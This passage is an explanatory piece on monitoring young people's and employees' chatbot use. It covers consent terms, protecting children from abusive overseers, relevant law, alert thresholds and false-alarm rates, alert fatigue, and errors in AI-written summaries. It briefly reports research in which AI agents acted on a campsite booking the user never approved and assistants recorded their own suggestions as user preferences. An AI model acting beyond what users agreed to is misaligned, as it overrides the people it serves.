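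Evidence for the benefits has similar gaps. Gaggle, a company that sells monitoring software to schools, claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes this software, points out that Gaggle designed the measure itself and argues that no comprehensive independent study has shown a gain in safety. The software may still have saved lives, but without such studies a school has little basis for judging whether the benefits justify the intrusion.

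### What to settle before monitoring starts

A signature on a form is a poor substitute for a conversation. In CDT's 2022 survey, most parents and students who used a school device had signed its terms and conditions, but fewer than half of those who signed recalled anything about how the school would track students online. Only 23% of students said their school had asked for their views on using student data and technology. A family can do better in ten minutes at the kitchen table. Maya and her parent might agree on these terms:

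| Question | Possible terms for Maya |
|---|---|
| Who sees what? | One parent receives weekly time figures, and a short summary if a conversation suggests a serious risk to her health or safety. |
| What does Maya see? | The same report at the same time, with space to correct it or add an explanation. |
| What allows the parent to see more? | A specific concern that remains after they have talked. The parent can then open conversations on that subject only. |
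| How long does wider access last? | Seven days, after which it ends unless they discuss it again. |
| What happens to the reports? | Nobody forwards them, and they disappear after 30 days unless someone needs one for medical care or a complaint. |
| Who else could receive a report? | An aunt whom Maya trusts, if a report concerns her parent. |

Letting the monitored person see the report makes mistakes easier to correct. EFF describes a case in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software labelled students' photographs as nudity and removed them from school accounts. Administrators, who couldn't see the pictures themselves, called in nearly a whole class to explain them. The students insisted that none contained nudity, but nobody could check. If Maya receives the same summary as her parent, she can point out that "stopped eating" should read "skipped lunch".

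Sometimes the monitored person should see the report only after a delay. An employer investigating theft, for example, may have good reason to wait a few days before telling the suspect. The terms can allow such delays if someone other than the investigator approves each one and sets an end date.

The conditions for wider access need to be specific enough that both sides can tell when they have been met. "If you've missed meals again and we can't work out why" gives Maya a fair idea of what will happen, while "if I'm worried" lets a parent open everything after any bad day. An employer could similarly limit wider access to cases where an agent has changed a customer's record without authorisation, and then open only the instructions that led to the change.

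Without a time limit, temporary monitoring easily becomes permanent. Prince and a co-author at EFF describe how GoGuardian, another school product, let teachers watch students' screens in sessions of up to eight hours. Teachers could schedule these back to back, at any time of day or night. Students couldn't opt out, and the only sign of monitoring was a browser extension. In CDT's 2022 survey, 63% of students were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but only 30% with monitoring at all times. Monitoring hours are therefore worth agreeing explicitly, especially for an employee who uses a work assistant at home.

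Deleting logs early reduces what a thief, a future buyer of the company or a curious relative could read, but it can also destroy evidence that the monitored person needs. For example, an employee accused of misusing an agent may want the log that proves otherwise. One solution is to keep the original available to the monitored person for some time after the overseer's copy expires. Employers and social agencies may also be legally required to keep certain records, and they should explain these requirements before monitoring begins.

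The terms should also protect people who never agreed to them. A report can leave out the name of a friend Maya mentions, unless the friend is in danger. The Lawrence school district removed the software from student journalists' devices after the students objected that it exposed their notes and unpublished work.

### When the overseer may be the danger

All these terms assume that the overseer wants to help. Suppose Maya had written that her stepfather weighed her every morning and hit her if she had gained weight. A summary sent to him would reveal that she had told someone, and he might punish her or take away her phone. The same problem arises if an employee asks an assistant how to report a manager's harassment and the manager receives the summary. A client planning to leave a violent partner may share an email account with that partner, who could then read any summary sent there.

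A safe system needs a second recipient for reports before any of this happens. The monitored person should be able to name one privately, because asking a child to choose in front of an abusive parent defeats the purpose. When a conversation suggests that the overseer is causing harm, the system should withhold the report from the overseer and send it to the second recipient or to a trained professional. For Maya, the report could go to a school counsellor or a child-protection worker, and for the employee, to someone outside the manager's line of authority.

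The overseer must not be able to detect the change. A notice that the system has withheld a report would alert Maya's stepfather almost as clearly as the report itself, and so would a sudden end to the weekly time figures. The system should keep sending the routine reports and hide the alternative recipient's name from the overseer.

Some teenagers will invent accusations to escape supervision, and language models will sometimes mistake an angry remark for a disclosure of abuse, so a trained person should quickly review any report withheld from the parent. Waiting a day for that review could harm a child who needs urgent care and whose parent is safe, so immediate danger calls for emergency help instead. Sending every report to the parent by default avoids these errors but puts the children with dangerous parents at greatest risk.

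Many dangers never appear in the log. A teenager may ask about being gay without mentioning that a parent has threatened to throw out any gay child, and no system can infer the threat from that question. In CDT's 2022 survey, 70% of LGBTQ+ students thought a school that learned of a student's identity through monitoring should tell nobody, while 26% of parents thought it appropriate to tell the student's parents. The parents' interest is understandable, but sexual orientation isn't a danger that requires action, so reporting it fails the necessity test. Reports should leave it out for every family. If the same conversation mentions self-harm, the alert can describe the self-harm without giving the reason.

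US health-privacy rules offer a precedent. Parents normally act for their child in dealings with a doctor and can see the child's medical records. But a doctor who reasonably believes that a parent has abused or may endanger the child can decline to recognize the parent as the child's representative, if the doctor judges that this is in the child's best interest.

### The law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

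In the US, federal rules on children's data mainly give rights to parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers children under 13, so it doesn't cover Maya. Online services that are aimed at those children, or that know a user is under 13, must in most cases get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. Parents can ask to see the information and have it deleted. Amendments with a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026 prohibit companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and require a written retention policy.

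When parents do the monitoring, federal wiretapping law may also apply. It generally prohibits intercepting a conversation unless one participant consents. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a parent could consent to recording on a child's behalf if the parent had a good-faith, objectively reasonable belief that recording was necessary and in the child's best interest. The case concerned telephone calls, but the court's condition resembles the necessity test.

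California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. As enacted, it does not require reports to parents.

The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain federal internet subsidies to monitor minors' online activity, but it expressly does not require them to track any identifiable user, so a school that tracks individual users can't justify it by this law alone. In *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, Hurkadli and Stewart argue that policy has fallen behind the spread of classroom surveillance.

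American employers have considerable freedom to monitor their employees. Federal wiretapping law has exceptions for some business uses and for consent, which an employer can often obtain through a workplace policy. Some states also require employers to disclose monitoring. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor email, internet use or telephone calls to give new employees written notice and get their acknowledgement.

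In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, explain how they use it and keep it no longer than necessary. These duties are close to the terms in Maya's table. When a service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for a child under 16, though a country can lower that age to as low as 13. The GDPR exempts purely household activities, so it will usually not restrict a parent who reads a child's messages at home, but it still applies to the company that produces the reports.

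The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors on online platforms recommend telling minors when a guardian activates a parental tool, showing a clear sign while monitoring is on, and guarding against misuse by guardians. The guidelines concern platforms under the Digital Services Act, so they may not cover a chatbot that doesn't let users share content with the public.

European employers can rarely rely on an employee's consent as the legal basis for monitoring, because the employee may fear the consequences of refusing. They usually need another legal basis and, for high-risk monitoring, a written assessment of its effects. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited most systems that infer emotions at work or in education. The European Commission interprets this ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it generally would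 not apply to a system that detects distress in typed messages.

The UK's version of the GDPR sets the age of consent for online services at 13. The UK also has a Children's Code, enforced by the data-protection regulator, which includes a standard on parental controls. Under this standard, a service that lets a parent monitor a child's activity should give the child an obvious sign while this is happening and explain the controls in terms suited to the child's age. Secret chatbot reports to Maya's parent would conflict with that standard. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the regulator expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, and to choose the least intrusive means. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

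The European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK as well as every EU country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had asked him to open a messaging account for customers. The employer recorded the account for about a week and then dismissed him for using it privately. The 45-page transcript included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not properly examined what justified the monitoring, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and whether he knew in advance how far it would go. An employer that summarises the conversations staff have with an AI assistant should be able to answer the same questions before it opens any logs.

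## Setting the threshold for an alert

Maya's family can agree that her parent will receive a summary "if a conversation suggests a serious risk", but software needs a more exact rule. Most alert systems use a *classifier*, a program that scores how likely each conversation is to need action. The *threshold* is the score at which the system sends an alert.

Suppose a classifier scores Maya's conversations from 0 to 1. Thursday's conversation gets 0.30, the two battle scenes get 0.45 and 0.20, and the homework stays below 0.02. With a threshold of 0.50, her parent gets no alerts. With 0.25, the parent gets alerts about Thursday's conversation and the first battle scene, and with 0.10, about all three. Lowering the threshold catches more of the events that need action, but it also sends more alerts about harmless conversations. No threshold would pick out Thursday's conversation alone, because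 one battle scene scored higher, so doing that would require a better classifier.

A score of 0.30 means a 30% chance that something is wrong only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the conversations scoring 0.30 turn out to need action. To check this, a company needs many conversations that people have judged separately, and serious ones are hard to collect because they are rare.

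### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

If 2,800 students all used a chatbot as much as Maya, they would have about 50,000 conversations with it a week. If ten of those conversations needed action, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would find nine and miss one. Even with 99% specificity, it would also flag 1% of the 49,990 harmless conversations, producing about 500 false alarms.

| Specificity | Alerts about real needs | False alarms | Precision |
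|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 99.98% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, precision equals

sensitivity × *b* ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

When *b* is tiny, even a small error rate on harmless conversations produces more false alerts than correct ones. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add only one correct alert, and the 500 false ones would remain.

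Real base rates do seem to be this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns such as suicidal thinking or psychosis as extremely rare. The company initially estimated, as quoted by Cyber Daily, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 25 of the 50,000 conversations (0.05%) needed action, precision would be about 4% at 99% specificity and 31% at 99.9%. OpenAI's figures cover users of all ages and leave out problems like Maya's, so a family or school can't use them as its own base rate.

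The same precision can mean very different workloads, depending on who receives the alerts. At 99% specificity, a single counsellor who received every alert would have to read 509 a week. If the alerts went to parents, an average family would get a false alarm about every five or six weeks, or about one a year at 99.9% specificity. A family whose child writes battle stories would get many more than average.

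### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the system should alert only when a real need was more likely than not. Most people think missing a suicidal child is much worse than worrying a parent for nothing, which justifies a lower threshold. A short calculation gives the threshold once someone has decided how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

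Let *p* be the probability that a conversation needs action, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the system sends an alert, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the alert is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If it sends nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Sending the alert is better when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

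which rearranges to

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. An alert would then be worth sending to a parent even if it had about a 98% chance of being false.

Whether an alert system is worth having can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm in the example counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 50. Sending no alerts would mean ten misses, or 500 units. The system with 99% specificity would produce 500 false alarms and one miss, or 550 units, which is slightly worse than sending no alerts. With 99.9% specificity, the total falls to 100. But if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, even the system with 99% specificity is far better than no alerts, at 1,000 units against 5,000. People who agree on all the probabilities can therefore still disagree about the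 threshold.

Companies rarely put numbers on the harm from false alarms and missed cases, but some describe which error worries them more. OpenAI says in *Introducing parental controls* that it may sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, but considers this better than staying silent. Trained staff review possible cases before an alert goes out. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) gives more weight to the risk of sending too many alerts. Instagram alerts a supervising parent only when a teen repeatedly tries to search for terms associated with suicide or self-harm within a short period, since unnecessary alerts could make all of them less useful. According to DIGIT, Meta chose this threshold after analysing how people search on Instagram and consulting its suicide and self-harm advisers.

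The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the recipient does. For Maya, it might be an awkward conversation at breakfast and the loss of some privacy. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a much worse outcome in Tennessee. A 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her complexion and called her "Mexican" made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell, although the context showed that she was not making a threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A threshold that is suitable when an alert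 leads to a phone call home may be far too low when it leads to an arrest.

### When false alarms use up attention

The cost rule treats every alert as a separate decision, so it doesn't account for how a false alarm on Monday can make someone less likely to read an alert on Thursday.

Suppose a system with a low threshold catches nine of ten serious events, but sends so many false alarms that overseers read only 40% of its alerts. On average, they act on 3.6 of the events. With a higher threshold, the system catches only seven, but if overseers read 90% of its alerts, they act on an average of 6.3. These response rates are invented. The low threshold would be better if overseers read more than 70% of its alerts, so a designer needs to measure how people respond as well as how accurate the classifier is.

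This decline in response is called *alert fatigue*, and most of the research on it comes from medicine. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsuitable doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors can usually *override* a warning, which means dismissing it and continuing. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates can be even higher for drug-allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used data from 2023 in which clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

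A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because dismissing an alert can be the right decision. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. Across the studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, probably because the alerts and the standards of judgement differed. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that measure, a clinic that had always ignored 80% of its alerts would not necessarily have alert fatigue, since the alerts themselves might be bad.

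In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. People might be overloaded by too many alerts, especially uninformative ones, or they might get used to an alert over time and stop noticing it. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and screening tests, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013.

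The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect, so being busy was not enough to explain the lower acceptance.

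The evidence against people simply getting used to alerts is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker's New York study was also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways from those who received fewer. The researchers did not check which rejected reminders were useful.

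Other evidence makes it plausible that the alerts themselves cause some of the problem. In a randomised trial of public-health messages, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that recipients remembered a message's content. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what the doctors prescribed, which suggests that those alerts had little effect, though a small one could have gone undetected.

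The clinical studies give less guidance on how many alerts are too many. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes the optimal number as unknown. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes, so researchers know much more about how doctors respond to alerts than about what happens to patients.

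### What carries over to parents

The medical percentages are a poor forecast for parents, whose situation differs from that of doctors. The clinicians in New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders and around 1,000 drug alerts a year, often in the middle of other work. An average parent in the 50,000-conversation example would receive about nine false alarms a year at 99% specificity. The parent also cares far more about their child, and may read every alert however many have been false.

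Low precision could still wear down a parent's trust. At 99% specificity, a family would get about 55 false alarms for each real alert, and the average family would wait roughly six years for a real one. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, people's tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding has been useful. If parents behave this way, most will have learned to ignore the alerts long before a useful one arrives. At 99.9% specificity, a family would get between five and six false alarms for each real alert, and only about one alert a year. A parent could take each alert seriously at that rate, though alerts that rare might also frighten them.

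Overreaction may be a bigger danger for parents than alert fatigue. A doctor has the training to dismiss a poor warning and the patient's records to check it against. Maya's parent may have neither, and a false alarm about self-harm could lead to a night of panic, a searched bedroom or a confiscated phone. None of the clinical studies above included parents, so we can only guess how they would respond to repeated false alarms.

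School counsellors' situation is closer to that of the doctors, because they receive alerts about many children and have to handle them alongside appointments and other duties. A manager responsible for several AI agents would face the same problem if every unusual action produced a message.

### False alarms in schools

The best evidence on false alarms about young people comes from school monitoring, although most of it concerns web pages and documents rather than chatbots. *GoGuardian* (Maass, Barnett and Kelley, 2023), an EFF report published with a quiz called the Red Flag Machine, examined what the widely used product of that name flagged. The researchers requested public records from 27 school districts. Eight provided data and two more sent partial records. After the company told them it had revised its keyword list, the researchers asked again and received full data from three districts.

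The lists contained tens of thousands of flagged web visits. In Imperial, a Californian district with about 4,400 students, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 visits in six days in March 2023, more than two per student. Thousands were attempts to play video games the school had blocked. Just over a hundred were searches overtly related to drugs, including some about the risks of marijuana. The only direct reference to suicide the researchers found was in a song title.

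Many errors came from matching words without regard to their meaning. The keyword "colon" led to flags on pages about punctuation and Christopher Columbus. GoGuardian also searched the code of web pages. It flagged the National Archives' scans of the US Constitution because the page's code, though not its visible text, contained the titles of books about Nazi concentration camps and Bloody Sunday in Selma.

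GoGuardian also offered Smart Alerts, which used a machine-learning classifier with a threshold of 50% confidence. The researchers call this threshold extremely low. By the cost rule, 50% would be reasonable for pornography, where a miss is perhaps no worse than a false accusation, and much too high for suicide. The confidence figures also seem to have been badly calibrated, which was a more basic problem than the threshold. Smart Alerts in one Texas district labelled a full-screen calculator and a search for advice on thumb-sucking as explicit. Out of dozens of alerts, only two appeared to involve explicit material, although a few others correctly identified searches about suicide.

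The report contains much less evidence about Beacon, GoGuardian's separate product for detecting the risk of suicide and violence, and only two districts supplied alerts from it. One sent a couple of dozen, most of them about plainly suicidal searches, but Beacon had also flagged a student who was looking for another word for a Western necktie on a crossword solver that listed "noose" among the answers. The other district sent a single alert, about the search "drive to die", which mostly brings up video games. These cases suggest that Beacon is more precise than the keyword flags, but there are too few to establish a rate.

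The study has other limits. EFF campaigns against this software, most of the districts it asked did not provide usable data, and some files were incomplete because GoGuardian could not export more than 10,000 entries at once. The researchers counted flags and gave examples, but did not measure precision on a random sample. They also did not estimate how much the software missed, and most of the browsing data they received covered only visits that it had flagged. Some flags that look trivial may be ones the school wanted. For example, a teacher might want alerts about students playing games during lessons, even though these have nothing to do with safety.

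GoGuardian told Maass and colleagues that its revised list contained only terms linked to schools' legal duties regarding explicit and harmful content. The company admits in its user guide that keyword flags can create "innocuous noise". A spokesperson said in The Record's *Probe of school surveillance software finds privacy abuses, inaccurate results* that schools have a responsibility to keep students safe online and that the product still gives students access to legitimate educational tools. GoGuardian now advertises that Beacon's AI drastically reduces false positives and estimates that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. Maass and colleagues found no public data on the results of Beacon's interventions with which to check such claims.

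The figures from Lawrence, Kansas, come closer to a measure of precision. Through a public-records request, the Associated Press obtained data on more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had reported to the school district over ten months. According to Lurye, school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In the photography class that officials had questioned about nudity, students with their own copies of the deleted pictures showed that the alert was false.

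A precision of just over a third is far higher than the 1.8% in the worked example, but the two are not directly comparable. Lawrence's figure covers many kinds of incident, some probably more common than a suicidal crisis, and depends on what officials counted as an issue. It also leaves out anything Gaggle missed. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one school board member called the choice a trade "for the greater good". If even a few of those detections prevented a death, many people would accept 800 false alarms, though the students whose work Gaggle deleted might still ask why the district needed so many.

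The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, then let its contract with Gaggle end in summer 2025. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reports that the district denies violating students' rights. The public rarely sees figures like these because companies keep their false-alarm rates private and schools may not record their own. Schools can also resist requests for information. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* describes the outcome of a dispute over student journalists' requests for records about Gaggle and its replacement.

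### Ways to reduce false alarms

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, but it also causes more misses. Several other changes can reduce interruptions at a smaller cost.

**Tiers of urgency.** A system can phone a parent about an immediate danger, send a silent message about a serious concern, and leave minor matters for the weekly report. Maya's missed lunches would call for a silent message, which her parent would see before breakfast on Friday. In the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The higher tiers probably covered more serious errors and put more pressure on doctors to respond, so the figures don't show how much the labels themselves helped. But the hospital sent more than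 52,000 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions, which suggests the lowest tier should not interrupt anyone. Tiers lose their value if a company marks too many alerts as urgent.

Batching combines several minor alerts into one daily or weekly message, so the overseer can choose when to read them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, doctors described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Batching is unsuitable for anything that could get worse before the next message, and the overseer can miss the most important item in a long batch.

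**Removing duplicates.** About a quarter of the reminders in the New York study, and almost a third of the drug alerts, repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a heart-failure trial that sent doctors 1,191 alerts and enrolled only 23 patients. The patients who enrolled typically needed two alerts. The median for all patients was 12 until the researchers changed the rules, which reduced it to six.

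For a parent, the system could add new information to an existing alert instead of sending another. If Maya mentioned skipping lunch again on Friday, her parent would see an update to Thursday's message. The system should still send a new alert if the situation became more serious, such as Maya writing that she had fainted. Repetition can itself be evidence, as in Meta's rule about repeated searches, so a system should count repeats even when it doesn't report each one.

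A classifier that reads the whole story will recognise Maya's battle scene as fiction more reliably than one that sees a single line. Context can also reveal a risk that no single message shows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT detect subtle or changing signs of risk over time. Using context is the most promising remedy because it can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, but only if the system uses the right context. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts that relied on diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Using more context also means the software analyses and perhaps stores more of what Maya writes, even if her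 parent never sees it.

Adjustable settings can fit alerts to the people who receive them. A parent whose child is recovering from an eating disorder, for example, may want a lower threshold for remarks about food. GoGuardian lets schools adjust Beacon's alerts by category, severity and time of day, snooze them, or pause them during holidays. But a school that pauses alerts for the summer may miss a crisis, and an annoyed parent may switch off a whole category after two false alarms.

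A slider marked "low" to "high" gives parents little idea of what they are choosing. If the company has measured the expected results, it could label each setting with them instead, such as "about one alert a year, and most will turn out to be nothing". The threshold also needs a minimum, because every false alarm about Maya shows her parent part of a conversation that nobody needed to see. She should know which setting her parent has chosen and when it changes.

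## Keeping a summary true to the log

A good threshold can flag Thursday's conversation for Maya's parent, who then has to rely on a few sentences a language model wrote about it. Caseworkers rely on AI-written social-care records in the same way, and managers rely on the reports AI agents write about their own work.

### How a summary can mislead

Most misleading summaries contain at least one of six errors:

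| Error | Misleading sentence about Maya's week | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Maya said she had lost five kilos." | Nothing about her weight |
| Contradiction | "Maya said she had eaten lunch every day." | Maya's statement that she had skipped lunch for two weeks |
| Omission | "Maya used the chatbot for homework and a fantasy story." | Both of those, and Thursday's conversation |
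| Wrong attribution | "Maya said she would talk to an adult she trusts." | The chatbot's suggestion that she do so |
| Lost context | "Maya threatened to kill everyone in the hall." | A threat by a character in her story |
| Changed severity | "Maya has stopped eating." | Skipped lunches, and nothing about other meals |

Only the omission example is literally true, but it misleads because a parent will take it as an account of the whole week.

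Wrong attribution is easy to overlook because the words do appear in the log. It could also do harm here, because a parent who believes Maya plans to talk to someone may wait for her to do it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes this error in AI assistants that keep notes about their users. One assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities, and later noted this as the user's preference, although the user had never chosen it. In another case, an assistant suggested booking campsites automatically and the user never agreed. When the researchers gave three agents a memory containing only the suggestion, all three went ahead with the booking.

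When a summary changes the severity of an event, the change often starts with a reasonable guess. *MemGuard* (2026), which classifies errors in the notes assistants store, gives the example of an assistant that records a loosely related remark as "User has anxiety disorder". A model could likewise turn two weeks of missed lunches into "eating disorder". A summary can also understate severity, for example by changing "two weeks" to "a few times".

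### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose Maya's parent receives this sentence: "On Thursday, Maya said she had skipped lunch for two weeks and would talk to an adult she trusts." A person or a program can check it in four steps:

1. *Split it into single claims.* Maya said she had skipped lunch, she said this had gone on for two weeks, and she said she would talk to an adult.
2. *Find the passage behind each claim.* Maya's message at 23:40 covers the lunches and the two weeks. The only mention of a trusted adult is in the chatbot's reply.
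3. *Test whether the passage supports the claim.* The speaker, the degree of certainty and the context all have to match. The claims about lunch pass. The claim about talking to an adult fails, because the chatbot wrote those words.
4. *Check separately for omissions.* This step starts from the log. The checker lists the important facts in it and looks for each one in the summary. Here, Maya's request for secrecy is missing.

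Splitting the sentence matters because a half-true sentence can otherwise pass. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), researchers asked people to compare a summary sentence with one sentence from the source and its immediate neighbours. They told people to count the source as support if it backed "some or all" of the information. Under that rule, the sentence about Maya would pass just because the log supports the part about the lunches.

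A summary can pass the first three steps and still leave out something the reader needs to know. The log supports both claims in "Maya used the chatbot for homework and a fantasy story", but that summary omits Thursday's conversation. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text in the summary to inspect. A checker that only looks up the summary's claims will therefore miss Thursday's conversation.

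Checking a summary for omissions requires deciding what is important, and models decide this inconsistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models rated the importance of details from medical consultations. Their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules it reached 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. For Maya's reports, the rules could require the summary to include any danger to her health, how long it had lasted, any request for secrecy and the chatbot's advice. They should also cover facts that make the situation less alarming, such as a remark that she had eaten a large dinner.

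A summary can also present someone's statement as fact. A log can show that Maya said she had skipped lunch for two weeks, but not whether she did. If the summary leaves out "said", it hides the possibility that she was exaggerating or testing how the chatbot would react.

### Error rates in recent studies

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Trained annotators found at least one invented or altered statement, called a *hallucination*, in 70.3% of the summaries. They also found that 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn and 20.8% presented something a speaker had said as a fact.

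The annotators were strict enough that a wrong digit in the title of a television show would count as an error, so many of these errors would not matter to a parent. But the pattern of omissions is a concern, because most of the missing turns came from the middle of a conversation. A summary would be more likely to leave out a remark about lunch halfway through a chat about algebra than one at the end.

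Newer models' summaries leave out fewer key facts, but it isn't clear that they contain fewer unsupported claims. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models from 2024 and 2025 summarise 1,800 conversations, including everyday chats, medical consultations and meetings. Another model checked the summaries for unsupported claims and omissions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included 81.7% of the key facts, compared with 59.6% for the older GPT-4o. But the conversations supported almost the same share of the facts in each model's summaries, 96.4% for GPT-5 and 96.3% for GPT-4o.

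The remaining 3.6% is approximate because the checking model also makes mistakes. Measured against human judgements, it had a *balanced accuracy* of 87%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on supported and unsupported facts.

The models were least faithful when summarising short everyday chats, where GPT-5's score fell to 93.1%. They left out the most from long material such as meetings and screenplays. A weekly summary of a teenager's chatbot use has to cover informal talk and a lot of text, so it could have both problems.

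Research on medical notes better shows how much the errors matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 18 set-ups to write 450 notes from 25 mock consultations. Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

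The doctors considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, but only 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions were so much more common, though, that there were 286 serious ones and 84 serious hallucinations. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because the model is now old and the researchers were developing prompts for their own product.

Products on sale in 2026 still make errors like these. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 consultations, run mostly in August 2026. The researchers asked two AI models to dismiss every suspected error they reasonably could, and a third to settle disagreements. Even so, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one confirmed error. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. An independent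 clinician later checked 12 of the confirmed errors and agreed with all of them.

The audit also showed how much an error rate depends on the reviewer's standard. The same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A vendor's claim that its summaries are "98% accurate" therefore means little unless the vendor explains what it counted and how strictly.

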